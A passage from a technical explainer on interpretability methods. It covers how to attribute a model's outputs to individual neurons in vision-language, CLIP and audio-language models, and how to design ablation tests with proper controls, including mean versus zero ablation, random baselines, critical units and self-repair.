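The difference also matters in real networks. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, studied ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier whose activations cannot be negative. They estimated how much each channel contributed to the top class score for 50,000 images, and found that a highly active channel can lower the score. They then grouped channels that tended to contribute together. To make the network fail on one class, they had to remove fewer channels when they chose them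 from these groups than when they chose them from groups based on activations.

### The first multimodal neurons in decoders

Schwettmann and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, were among the first to look for neurons that turn visual information into words. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes how they froze the weights of a transformer trained only on text and connected it, through a single linear projection, to an image encoder trained without any text. They found that the translation from pictures into words happened deeper in the transformer rather than in the projection alone. Some neurons there responded to particular visual concepts and had a causal effect on the captions.

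They selected these neurons using gradients, according to Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023) in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*. The gradient of a score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes as that activation changes slightly. Unlike direct vocabulary projection, it includes effects that pass through later layers.

Pan and colleagues proposed a simpler method that needs no gradients. They wrote the final residual stream as the sum of the input embedding, every attention output and every MLP output, then split the MLP part into single neurons. For each neuron, this gives the same product as direct vocabulary projection. They calculated this product at the last position, just before the model produced a noun, and ranked the neurons of all layers together. If a noun had several tokens, they used only the first.

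In LLaVA and InstructBLIP, the highest-scoring neurons for 1,000 captioned photographs were mostly in the higher layers. The score may explain part of this result, because it leaves out any effect a neuron has by activating later neurons, and that effect can be large for neurons in early layers.

A neuron can score highly by responding to the text so far rather than to the picture, so Pan and colleagues ran further checks. They mapped where in the image the selected neurons were active, shuffled the image patches to see whether the same neurons still ranked highest, and counted how many top neurons different pictures of the same thing had in common. The last two checks are less informative than they look. For example, if the model still says "dog" after the shuffling, neurons that promote the word "dog" will probably rank highly again, whether or not they respond to dogs.

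The specificity test compared a neuron's average contribution to related words with its average contribution to random words. But the related words were the ones the neuron promoted most, so their average was almost certain to be higher.

### Attribution patching

Researchers can measure a neuron's full effect, including the part that passes through later layers, with activation patching. For example, they might run a model on a photograph of a dog, replace one neuron's activation with its value on a photograph of a cat, and record how the score for "dog" changes. Each neuron at each position needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla 70B, a text-only language model, has 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

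Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. If $a$ is the neuron's activation on the original input, $a'$ its activation on the alternative input, and $L$ the score of interest, the estimated effect of the replacement is

$$\hat I=(a'-a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

with the gradient taken on the original input. The method needs one forward pass for each input and a single backward pass, however many neurons there are. If a neuron's activation is 3 for the dog and 1 for the cat, and the gradient is 0.2, the estimate is −0.4. If the later layers and the final normalisation did not react to the neuron at all, the gradient would simply be the match between its output vector and the word's direction. Attribution patching can therefore be thought of as direct vocabulary projection extended to the indirect routes, and applied to a difference between two inputs.

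Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, give an example from text-only models. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". Many neurons may respond differently to "key" and "keys" without affecting the verb. A neuron gets a high score only if its activation differs between the two prompts and the choice of verb is sensitive to that activation.

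They used this method to select the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks in six models. They then tested the selection by replacing those neurons' activations while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks belonged to the same domain, such as formal reasoning, and by 2.5% when they did not. This is good evidence that the selected sets contain neurons that matter, but it doesn't show that the estimate is right for each neuron or that the method found all the important ones.

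The estimate can be badly wrong because it extends a straight line from the original activation to the alternative one. Kramár and colleagues describe two ways in which this hides important components, one of which is saturation. If an attention weight follows the curve $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and patching lowers $z$ from 6 to −2, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of about 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the linear estimate is a drop of only 0.02. For attention, they recalculate the weights exactly and use the linear estimate only for the later steps.

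Attribution patching can also fail when a neuron's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a patch raises a score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its true effect is 1. But if the linear estimate overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.1, and a fairly important neuron looks negligible. To reduce this risk, Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then average the absolute values. They also recommend using attribution patching only as a first filter and checking the top candidates with real patches. This check removes false positives but can't recover a neuron that the filter missed, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components, which gives a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be.

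Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network bends the response. If $M(a)$ is the score as a function of one neuron's activation, with everything else about the input fixed, and $\delta=a'-a$, the true effect is

$$M(a+\delta)-M(a)=M'(a)\,\delta+\tfrac12 M''(a)\,\delta^2+\text{remainder}$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion. Zhang and Wang suggest dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first, and distrusting the estimate if the ratio is near or above 1. The curvature $M''$ in the second term must be computed for the whole downstream network. In their tests on text-only models, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature instead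 gave errors of more than 750%, which was worse than no correction.

In the saturation example, the second term is about −0.08 and the first about −0.02, and the ratio of 4 correctly indicates that the estimate is unreliable. But even with the second term added, the predicted fall is only 0.10, compared with an actual fall of 0.88, because the change is too large for a single step. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into smaller steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

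For vision-language models, finding suitable pairs of inputs may be as difficult as the mathematics. Han and colleagues could change a single word and keep the two prompts the same length. Two photographs of the same size also give the same number of tokens, but the same patch may show an ear in one and grass in the other. The activation differences then reflect everything that differs between the pictures, not just the animal.

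### Ranking neurons through attention heads

Wang, Hu and Jiang designed their method, HONES, to work without matched inputs or gradients. It ranks neurons for a task, such as answering questions about pictures, rather than for a concept such as dogs. They applied it to LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four tasks: visual question answering, reading text in images, captioning, and matching images with text. All four tasks used the same 12,000 photographs: 7,000 to find neurons, 2,000 to tune an intervention and 3,000 for testing.

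HONES starts with attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. It replaces each head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer and measures how much performance falls. It then keeps the most important heads, 30 in LLaVA and 25 in Qwen.

Next they used direct vocabulary projection to calculate each neuron's contribution to the correct answer. Since answers can have several tokens, they added up the tokens' unembedding vectors and rescaled the sum to length 1. For captions, they gave rarer words more weight, so that "the" counted for less than "giraffe".

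Finally, they disabled the important heads one at a time and recalculated the contributions. A neuron's HONES score is the average fall in its contribution, weighted by the importance of the heads:

$$I_n=\sum_h w_h\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(c_n-c_n^{(h\text{ disabled})},\,0\right)\right]$$

Suppose two heads are important, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A neuron contributes 0.6 to the answer, but only 0.1 without the first head and 0.5 without the second. Its score is the weighted sum of these two drops, 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4. Another neuron contributes 0.9 with or without either head, so it scores zero. It may be promoting answers that are common for any picture.

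Disabling a head affects only later computations, so neurons in layers before the first important head always score zero, even if they strongly affect the output. The choice of heads therefore partly determines where HONES can find neurons. Wang and colleagues found neurons mainly in the middle layers (10 to 20) and the deepest layers (beyond 25).

To compare methods, they switched off the top 1% of neurons in each ranking. The table gives the relative fall in performance on visual question answering, in percent:

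| Ranking | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Activation entropy | 3.2 | −2.4 |
| Mean activation | 6.8 | 22.1 |
| Activation probability | 11.3 | 5.0 |
| Direct contribution to the output | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| HONES without the heads | 10.2 | 11.0 |
| Change in the answer's probability | 16.5 | 19.4 |
| Patching neurons in groups | 18.0 | 20.1 |
| Gradient-based ranking | 20.8 | 24.5 |
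| HONES | 27.3 | 36.5 |

HONES caused the most damage in both models. It reduced LLaVA's accuracy from 65.2% to about 47%, a relative fall of 27.3%. The result without the heads suggests that direct vocabulary projection is not enough by itself, and randomly chosen heads gave little improvement (9.7% and 13.0%).

Whether it is better to rank neurons by their contribution to the output or by how strongly they respond seems to depend on the model, though. In Qwen, ranking by mean activation did more damage than most of the output-based methods, but in LLaVA it did less than any of them.

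Averaged over the four tasks, HONES lowered performance by 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen. Mean activation, the best of the three response-based rankings, lowered it by 8.9% and 12.0%. The averages for the response-based rankings may contain a mistake, because each ranking has the same figure for reading text in both models, to two decimal places, which might be a copying error.

The damage also isn't specific to one task. When Wang and colleagues divided the selected neurons by how many tasks they served, those shared between tasks generally mattered more than those selected for only one, particularly when one of the tasks was question answering. A method that looks for the largest damage may therefore tend to find neurons useful for many things, which makes it good at finding important neurons but less suitable for finding neurons specific to one concept, such as Irish culture or dogs.

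Wang and colleagues also tried to improve the models by multiplying the activation of each neuron in the most damaging group by its own learned factor, with the original weights frozen. A penalty kept the adjusted model's predictions close to those of the original. Accuracy on question answering rose from 65.2% to 67.3% in LLaVA and from 67.5% to 69.1% in Qwen. Learning factors for random neurons changed accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. A single factor for the whole group, chosen by searching over several values, raised accuracy less, to 66.6% in LLaVA and 68.0% in Qwen.

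The gains carried over weakly to other datasets. With the original factors, the average score over four new tests rose from 0.510 to 0.515 in LLaVA and from 0.570 to 0.573 in Qwen. Learning new factors on a fifth of the new data raised the averages to 0.526 and 0.579, respectively. The comparison with random neurons is convincing evidence that HONES finds neurons with unusual influence over the answer. But training can raise scores by using any influential neuron, so the gains don't show what these neurons compute.

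### In CLIP, most of the effect passes through attention

CLIP doesn't write words, so it has no vocabulary to project onto, but its text encoder can serve the same purpose. Comparing a neuron's effect on the image's output vector with the text vector for "dog" indicates whether the neuron makes the image more similar to "dog". It is difficult to work out what the neuron contributes to the output vector.

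Gandelsman and colleagues distinguish direct, second-order and indirect effects. A neuron's direct effect is what it adds to the class token, after the final projection $P$:

$$P\,a_0\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $a_0$ is the neuron's activation on the class token. The image tokens don't appear in this formula, because the output comes only from the class token. A neuron could therefore be highly active on every patch of a dog and have no direct effect. Gandelsman and colleagues had earlier found that the direct effects of CLIP's MLP layers are almost the same for every image, so they carry little information about what distinguishes one image from another.

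For the activity on the patches to affect the output, attention has to carry it to the class token. The second-order effect adds up what every later attention head carries:

$$\phi(I)=\sum_{l'>l}\sum_h\sum_i \big(a_i\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\big)\,\big(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w_{\text{out}}\big)$$

The first bracket depends on the image. It multiplies the neuron's activation on token $i$ by $\alpha_i^{l',h}$, the attention weight from the class token to that token in head $h$ of layer $l'$. The second bracket depends only on the model's weights. In it, the matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$ describes how the head transforms the neuron's output vector. If a neuron has an activation of 2 on a patch showing a dog's ear, a head gives that patch an attention weight of 0.4, and the transformed output vector has a match of 0.5 with the text vector for "dog", this route adds 2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4 towards "dog". If the attention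 weight were 0, the same activation would add nothing through this route.

Researchers measure a neuron's indirect effect by replacing its activation with its average value, running the rest of the network, and recording how the output changes. This measurement covers every route from the neuron to the output, but it also includes self-repair, in which later components change their own output and make up for part of the loss.

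Gandelsman and colleagues compared two ways of removing neurons' contributions in CLIP ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers, using average values from about 5,000 ImageNet photographs. When they replaced the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 with their averages, classification accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the neurons' activations with their averages and let later layers recompute, accuracy fell only to 52.3%. They attribute the smaller drop to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for the change.

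The 52.3% is the model's performance when layer 9 can no longer respond to the image. For the 29.6%, the researchers run the later layers as usual, then replace the part of the output vector that layer 9 supplied through attention. This second figure measures how much the original answers relied on that part, not how the model would perform with the neurons off. Self-repair is a plausible reason for the gap, but the indirect effect also includes routes that the second-order calculation omits, such as those through later neurons.

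The largest second-order effects came from layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. The researchers conclude that each neuron has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. When they replaced a neuron's second-order effect with its average on most images, leaving out those with the largest effects, they lost little accuracy. Accuracy dropped clearly when they replaced it only on the 100 images with the largest effects.

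A neuron's second-order effect also points in roughly the same direction across images. For each neuron, one direction $r_n$ explained 48.2% of the variance in second-order effects, compared with 11.0% for indirect effects. Using only this direction, with a strength that depended on the image, hardly changed the model's accuracy, so most of the remaining variance seems to matter little for classification.

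This gives each neuron a vector, $r_n$, in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. Researchers can describe a neuron by writing $r_n$ as a weighted sum of a few text vectors. For one neuron, the leading words included "snowy" and "frost", but many neurons mix unrelated concepts. Researchers can also start with a class and look for the neurons whose $r_n$ most strongly matches its text vector, positively or negatively. Once $r_n$ is known for each neuron, this ranking needs no images of the class, unlike a selectivity score.

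Gandelsman and colleagues tested such rankings by trying to fool CLIP. For a classifier choosing between two classes, they took the 100 neurons that contributed most to telling the classes apart, listed the words associated with those neurons, and generated images from the words. For dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 images made with the second-order method fooled the classifier, compared with 6.3 when the descriptions were based on indirect effects and 0.3 when the neurons were random. For four other pairs of classes, only 5.3 to 8.0 out of 100 images made with the second-order method fooled the classifier, still more than with any alternative.

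In another test, they averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons that best matched a class name to find which pixels belonged to the object. This labelled 78.1% of pixels correctly, against 76.5% for an earlier method based on direct effects, which suggests that neurons selected by their output are also active where the object appears in the image.

The method treats the attention weights as given, so it misses neurons that influence which patches the model attends to. It also leaves out the effects of one neuron on another. In the larger ViT-L-14, removing second-order effects did less damage, and the damage was spread over more layers.

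### Can activation size identify a concept?

In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to what they call the activation-magnitude assumption, that a larger activation means a unit's concept plays a larger part in the computation. They point out that activation can increase without the concept being present in the model's reasoning, and that negative activations can support a concept. Methods based on the input are also unhelpful when the model makes a mistake. If CLIP calls a sea anemone a feather boa, a list of units that respond to sea anemones does not explain the answer.

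MICLIP learns a linear map from a layer's residual stream into CLIP's embedding space. It is trained to map each image's activations close to both CLIP's text vector for the model's predicted label and CLIP's vector for the image. MICLIP scores a unit for a concept by setting all other units to zero, applying the map, and taking the cosine similarity between the result and the concept's text vector. If the map has no bias term, this score depends on the sign of the unit's activation but not on its size.

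The "neurons" in this study are single coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP block. Shi and colleagues chose five of them for each ImageNet class and either doubled their activations or set them to zero. The table compares MICLIP with a selection by activation size, showing the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Model | Activation size, doubled | Activation size, removed | MICLIP, doubled | MICLIP, removed |
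|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +2.27 | −8.98 | +5.32 | −17.24 |
| ViT-B/16 classifier | −0.19 | −1.43 | +0.18 | −0.04 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | −8.05 | −23.30 | +1.10 | −1.50 |

In ResNet-50, MICLIP was clearly better than activation size for finding units that raise accuracy when doubled and lower it when removed. In CLIP, removing the units with the largest activations did far more damage than removing the units chosen with MICLIP, but doubling the units with the largest activations also lowered accuracy. Shi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that these were not the units for the class, since strengthening those should help. The units with the largest activations may do something that every classification needs, so that any large change to them is harmful.

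But MICLIP didn't find a large effect in CLIP either. Removing the five coordinates it selected lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 59.6%. The drop was 17.7 points when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. CLIP may not represent classes in single coordinates.

Activation size works almost perfectly in one place, the output layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. There it identified the right class for 99.4% of neurons, compared with 100% for MICLIP. This is expected because a neuron's activation in that layer is itself the score for its class.

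MICLIP's link to the output is weaker than a contribution score's, because the map learns which activations occur with which predictions, not which activations cause them. Shi and colleagues also trained versions of the map on only one of its two targets, images or predicted labels. In CLIP, removing the coordinates chosen by the image-only version caused a drop of 4.1 points, although this varied a lot between runs, compared with 1.2 points for the label-only version.

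## How does an ablation test work, and which controls does it need?

An ablation test compares a model's performance before and after researchers overwrite the activations of selected neurons. The weights stay the same, and the later layers process the new values. If performance drops, the original activations mattered for the task. To conclude anything about a concept, researchers also need to consider the replacement values and other possible causes of the drop.

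### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs, and resample ablation to the value the neuron had on another input, usually one chosen at random. Since a neuron with activation $a$ adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream, replacing $a$ with a value $v$ removes

$$(a-v)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

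Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 over all inputs and 2.3 on pictures of dogs. On a typical dog picture, zero ablation removes 2.3 times the neuron's output vector. About 87% of that is not specific to dogs, because the neuron adds 2.0 times the vector on an average input. Mean ablation removes only the remaining 0.3. Resample ablation substitutes the neuron's value on another input, so the amount removed depends on that input. If the substituted value is 1.8, the ablation removes 0.5; if it is 2.6, the ablation adds 0.3. Over many random inputs, resampling also removes 0.3 on average, but it makes the neuron's output vary in ways unrelated to the picture, which can itself disrupt the model.

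Zero ablation shows what happens when the neuron contributes nothing, while mean ablation shows what happens when its contribution no longer depends on the input. Mean ablation is closer to what researchers usually want to know about a concept neuron, and it fits better with scores such as the mean activation difference, which also subtract a baseline. The choice matters less for neurons that are normally almost inactive. If a neuron's activation averages 0.02 on all inputs and 0.30 on dogs, zero ablation lowers its average on dogs by 0.30 and mean ablation lowers it by 0.28.

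The effect of mean ablation also depends on the reference set, the images used to compute the average. If researchers use only dog pictures, mean ablation keeps the neuron's typical response to dogs and removes only how its response varies between dog pictures.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They take a pair of matched inputs, such as a true statement and a false version of it, on which a neuron has activations $a$ and $a'$. Replacing $a$ with $v$ then gives a dose of

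$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},\qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2},\qquad \Delta=a'-a$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 makes the activation the same for both inputs, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has on the other input. Suppose the neuron in the example has an activation of 2.3 on a dog picture and 1.7 on a matching picture without the dog. Mean ablation sets the activation to the midpoint, 2.0, which is a dose of 0. Zero ablation is a dose of about −6.7, because 0 is almost seven times as far below the midpoint as 1.7 is.

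However, mean ablation doesn't always give a dose of 0. In tests on four text-only language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that the dose could reach 5.1 in absolute value, because some pairs produced almost the same activation and the formula divides by the difference. Resample ablation from an evenly mixed pool had two about equally likely outcomes. A replacement from the same class changed almost nothing, while one from the opposite class reversed the signal.

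### States that the model never meets in use

The example neuron might never fall below 1.5 on any real input. The later layers would then have been trained on a residual stream that always contains at least 1.5 times the neuron's output vector, so it is hard to predict how they will react when zeroing removes it completely. If the model then fails on dog pictures, the cause may be this unfamiliar state rather than missing information about dogs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that any ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce. They advise against zeroing in particular because it changes the length of the residual stream vector the most.

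The length matters because of normalisation. Before a decoder computes its token scores, it divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. An ablation that shortens the stream lowers this number to some $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. For a component with no other components after it, the score of the correct token changes by

$$\Delta\text{score}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

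where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the component's direct contribution. Suppose the score is 15 and the component supplies 0.5 of it. If removing the component makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02, the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. At a ratio of 1.05 it rises by about 0.23, so the component seems to have been harmful although it was helping.

Rushing and Nanda measured this ratio for an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Zeroing another head in the same model sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had been supporting the correct token.

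Mean ablation can also create unrealistic states. A neuron that is 0 on half of all inputs and 4 on the other half averages 2, a value it never takes. Setting thousands of neurons to their averages at once also produces a combination of values that no picture would. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by taking all the replacement values from one other input, so that those values do occur together in the model.

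### What else could explain the drop?

Suppose researchers identify 1,000 neurons in a decoder as dog neurons and ablate them, and accuracy on questions about dogs falls from 90% to 70%. Accuracy could have fallen this much even if the neurons had nothing to do with dogs.

Removing any 1,000 neurons might have had the same effect. To rule this out, researchers ablate several random sets of 1,000 neurons. Each random set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, because selected neurons often cluster in a few layers and some layers may be more sensitive to damage than others.

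Removing the selected neurons may also have a larger effect just because they are more active. Most scores favour neurons that are active on the test inputs, whereas many random neurons are almost inactive, so removing them hardly changes anything. A fair comparison would use neurons for which the removed vector, $(a-v)\,w_{\text{out}}$, has a similar length, or whose removal changes the model's output by a similar amount overall.

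Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, used particularly strict matching to test whether their result depended on the three attention heads they had removed from the language model GPT-2 small. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the original set in damage to the task, change in the output and depth in the network. This took little compute because each set had only three heads. Matching thousands of neurons is harder, and researchers who want to compare the damage caused by different sets can't also match the sets on damage.

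A control set matched for size and layer still wasn't selected for responding to anything. The score might be high for neurons that are important whatever the concept. Researchers can test this by using the same score to select 1,000 neurons for cats, removing them, and checking how well the model answers questions about dogs. If this does as much damage as removing the dog neurons, the effect isn't specific to dogs. Both sets may contain neurons that respond to animals in general, or neurons that the model needs for every question.

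Another possibility is that the ablation has damaged the model in general. Researchers therefore also test the model on unrelated tasks, such as counting objects or reading signs. These tasks have to be about as fragile as the original one. Suppose the correct answer usually leads by 1 point on dog questions and by 5 points on counting questions. An ablation that takes 2 points off every lead would ruin the answers about dogs and leave counting intact, although it did the same damage to both. Researchers can also run the reverse test by removing counting neurons. If this damages counting more than it damages answers about dogs, a difference in fragility can't explain both results.

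Testing only one set size can also mislead. Ablating 100 neurons may do no damage, while ablating 50,000 may make the model fail at everything. Testing many sizes shows whether some range impairs only the target task, and whether the damage builds up gradually or appears when one particular neuron is added. Finally, researchers should select neurons on some pictures and test them on others, because otherwise the result may reflect quirks of the pictures used for selection.

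### A design that combines these controls

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) used most of these controls together in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*. They studied models that answer questions about sound recordings, but the design would work equally well for pictures. One of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, has the same number of decoder neurons as the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

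For each label, such as "angry", they ranked neurons by mean activation difference, once on recordings and once on written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry." They used a fifth of the data to select the neurons near the top of both lists, and tested on separate data. To test a task such as recognising emotions, they pooled the neurons for all its labels and set those neurons' activations to zero. They repeated this for 14 set sizes, from 2 to about 500,000 neurons, and measured accuracy on that task and on the three others.

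They summarised each curve by its onset, the smallest set that lowered accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, provided that accuracy stayed down for all larger sets. For a model that starts at 80%, this means falling below 72%. The table gives the number of zeroed neurons at which the target task began to fail, followed by the number at which the other tasks did:

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni | DeSTA2.5-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
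|---|---|---|---|
| Animal sounds | 1,745 / 36,014 | 5,973 / 5,973 | 984 / 123,275 |
| Emotion | 1,618 / 71,812 | 10,336 / 26,763 | 5,862 / 180,203 |
| Speaker's gender | 1,255 / 264,115 | 317 / 93,948 | 74,073 / 251,664 |
| Spoken language | 3,817 / 107,461 | 5,430 / 5,430 | 19,538 / 102,782 |

In ten of the twelve cases, the target task failed first. In Qwen2.5-Omni, impairing the other tasks required ablating about 44 times as many emotion neurons as impairing emotion recognition did. Each task is the target once and a control three times, so this pattern is hard to explain by one task being more fragile than the rest. Random sets of neurons damaged emotion recognition only when they were much larger than the set of emotion neurons that impaired it.

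The onsets in the table are approximate, because each set of neurons was about twice as large as the one before and the test data were limited. When Lin and colleagues repeatedly resampled the test questions, the onset for emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni ranged from 133 to 5,996 neurons. In nine of the ten cases, the target task still failed first in at least 90% of the resamples. The exception was gender in Audio Flamingo 3, where it failed first in only 39%.

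An onset also marks the start of a decline, not the loss of the ability. Ablating the largest of three emotion sets examined more closely in Qwen2.5-Omni reduced accuracy on emotions by 18.6% of its original value. Random sets caused drops of 2.2% to 3.9%, and accuracy on the other tasks fell by up to 7.4%. The effect was clearly larger for emotions, but the model could still recognise most of them.

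They also checked whether accuracy fell because the model gave wrong answers or because it stopped giving usable ones. At the onsets, unusable answers appeared only for gender in Audio Flamingo 3, where they made up 2% of responses and accounted for 0.8 points of a 6.2-point drop in accuracy.

Between 48% and 73% of the neurons in each emotion set in Qwen2.5-Omni came from the last quarter of the layers, so their location could explain the effect of zeroing them. Lin and colleagues compared the selected neurons with random neurons from the same layers only in a related experiment, in which they shifted activations instead of zeroing them. The selected neurons kept almost all of their advantage over random neurons in that experiment, so the layers are less likely to explain the zeroing result, though they still could.

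The other gap concerns the requirement that neurons respond to both sound and text. Lin and colleagues also zeroed the same number of neurons chosen only for their response to recordings, and this did about as much damage. They conclude that recognition relies on the neurons shared with text, even though many of these are less specific to the recordings. That seems right, but the comparison doesn't show that neurons are important because they are shared with text.

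### Four units that disable LLaVA

Removing a handful of critical units can break a whole model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for such units in two older generative models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B. They gave each model 300 pictures from each of ten categories, including dogs, cars and cups, and prompted it to describe the object. They ranked LLaVA's units by activation size and InstructBLIP's by activation size multiplied by gradient size. They then masked units from the top of each ranking down and tested the model on 100 other pictures per category.

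Lu and colleagues made LLaVA collapse by masking only four units. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model rates a text, rose from between 2 and 3 to more than 10,000, and the output became empty or repetitive. The four units are output channels of MLP blocks, each a single coordinate of what a block adds to the residual stream, rather than neurons in the usual sense. When they masked hidden neurons instead, LLaVA collapsed after five. Masking the same number of random units had a negligible effect.

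Ablating the same units caused the collapse for all ten categories, and the model also failed on text-only questions. These units are therefore not specific to dogs or cars, but an ablation test could easily make them look that way. Suppose a researcher ranks the 352,256 hidden neurons in LLaVA's decoder by how strongly they respond to dogs, ablates the top 1% (about 3,500), and finds that the model can no longer describe dogs. If the ablated set includes the five critical units, the rest may be irrelevant to the failure.

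An ordinary random control probably wouldn't reveal this. A random 1% of neurons has only a 5% chance of including even one of the five, and almost no chance of including them all. The researcher would find that ablating 3,500 random neurons does no harm while ablating 3,500 dog neurons does severe damage, and might conclude that the damage occurs because those neurons respond to dogs.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't necessarily keep such neurons out. A neuron whose activation is 505 on dogs and 500 on everything else is a very poor dog detector. But its mean activation difference is 5, which is more than the entire activation of many other neurons, so it could still rank near the top.

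Testing the model on unrelated tasks would reveal a complete collapse, but partial damage is harder to recognise. When Lu and colleagues masked LLaVA's hidden neurons one at a time on pictures of cars, perplexity stayed stable for the first four, while the CLIP score, which rates how well a description fits its picture, dropped from 31 to 21, about the level of unrelated pictures and texts. LLaVA's sentences had begun to fill with meaningless tokens such as "archivi", so the drop in score does not by itself show that the model could no longer recognise the cars.

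Researchers can guard against this by comparing the sets for different concepts, then separately ablating the neurons they share and the neurons unique to each concept. It would also help to ablate a random set matched for activation size, and to plot the effect against the number of neurons ablated, starting from one. Another useful test would be to hold LLaVA's critical units at their average activations. If the model no longer collapses, it depends on the units' usual output but not on any information they carry about the picture.

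InstructBLIP was much more robust. Making it collapse required ablating between 1,200 and 3,100 hidden neurons for nine of the categories, and 10,600 for trains. For output channels, the range was 1,000 to 2,800, with 14,400 for trains. Lu and colleagues describe 1,200 neurons as less than a millionth of the model's parameters, but they reach that figure by dividing the number of neurons by the number of weights. Each hidden neuron has 12,288 weights, so 1,200 neurons are roughly 0.2% of the parameters.

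They conclude that these models are most vulnerable in the language part, because damage to the visual parts never caused a complete collapse. LLaVA's descriptions stopped matching the pictures only after they masked 17% to 30% of the units in the vision encoder, or 61% to 97% of those in the projector. But InstructBLIP also has a weak point on the visual side, its Q-Former, a small network that condenses the encoder's output before passing it to the decoder. After they masked only 30 to 150 of the Q-Former's 9,216 units, the model wrote fluent sentences that no longer matched the picture. InstructBLIP's ability to see depends on far fewer units in the Q-Former than in the decoder.

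### When an ablation has no effect

A model may have used the ablated neurons even if it performs almost as well without them. Other neurons may duplicate their function, or later components may compensate for part of the loss, an effect called self-repair.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda then studied individual attention heads on ordinary text, across several models. They define self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's own direct contribution:

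$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

They found self-repair in many heads of the later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution. Normalisation alone could make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, although they treat this figure as a rough guide. Another part came from neurons that had partly cancelled the head's effect and cancelled less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most important of these neurons replaced at least 10% of one head's contribution in more than 40% of the cases they examined. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible often differed between prompts. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

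Two studies from 2026 offer more specific explanations, and an invented example shows how they differ. In two networks, neuron P adds 1 point to the score for "dog", but removing P lowers that score by only 0.3. In the first network, neuron N is a backup that adds nothing while P is active and 0.7 when P is removed. In the second, N is a counterweight that subtracts 0.7 while P is active and nothing when P is removed.

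| Change in the score for "dog" | N is a backup | N is a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Remove P | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remove N | 0 | +0.7 |
| Remove both | −1.0 | −0.3 |

Removing P causes the same small drop in both networks, but for different reasons. If N is a backup, the drop is small because N has taken over a function that the model still needs. If N is a counterweight, P's net contribution was never more than 0.3 points, because N cancelled the rest of its effect.

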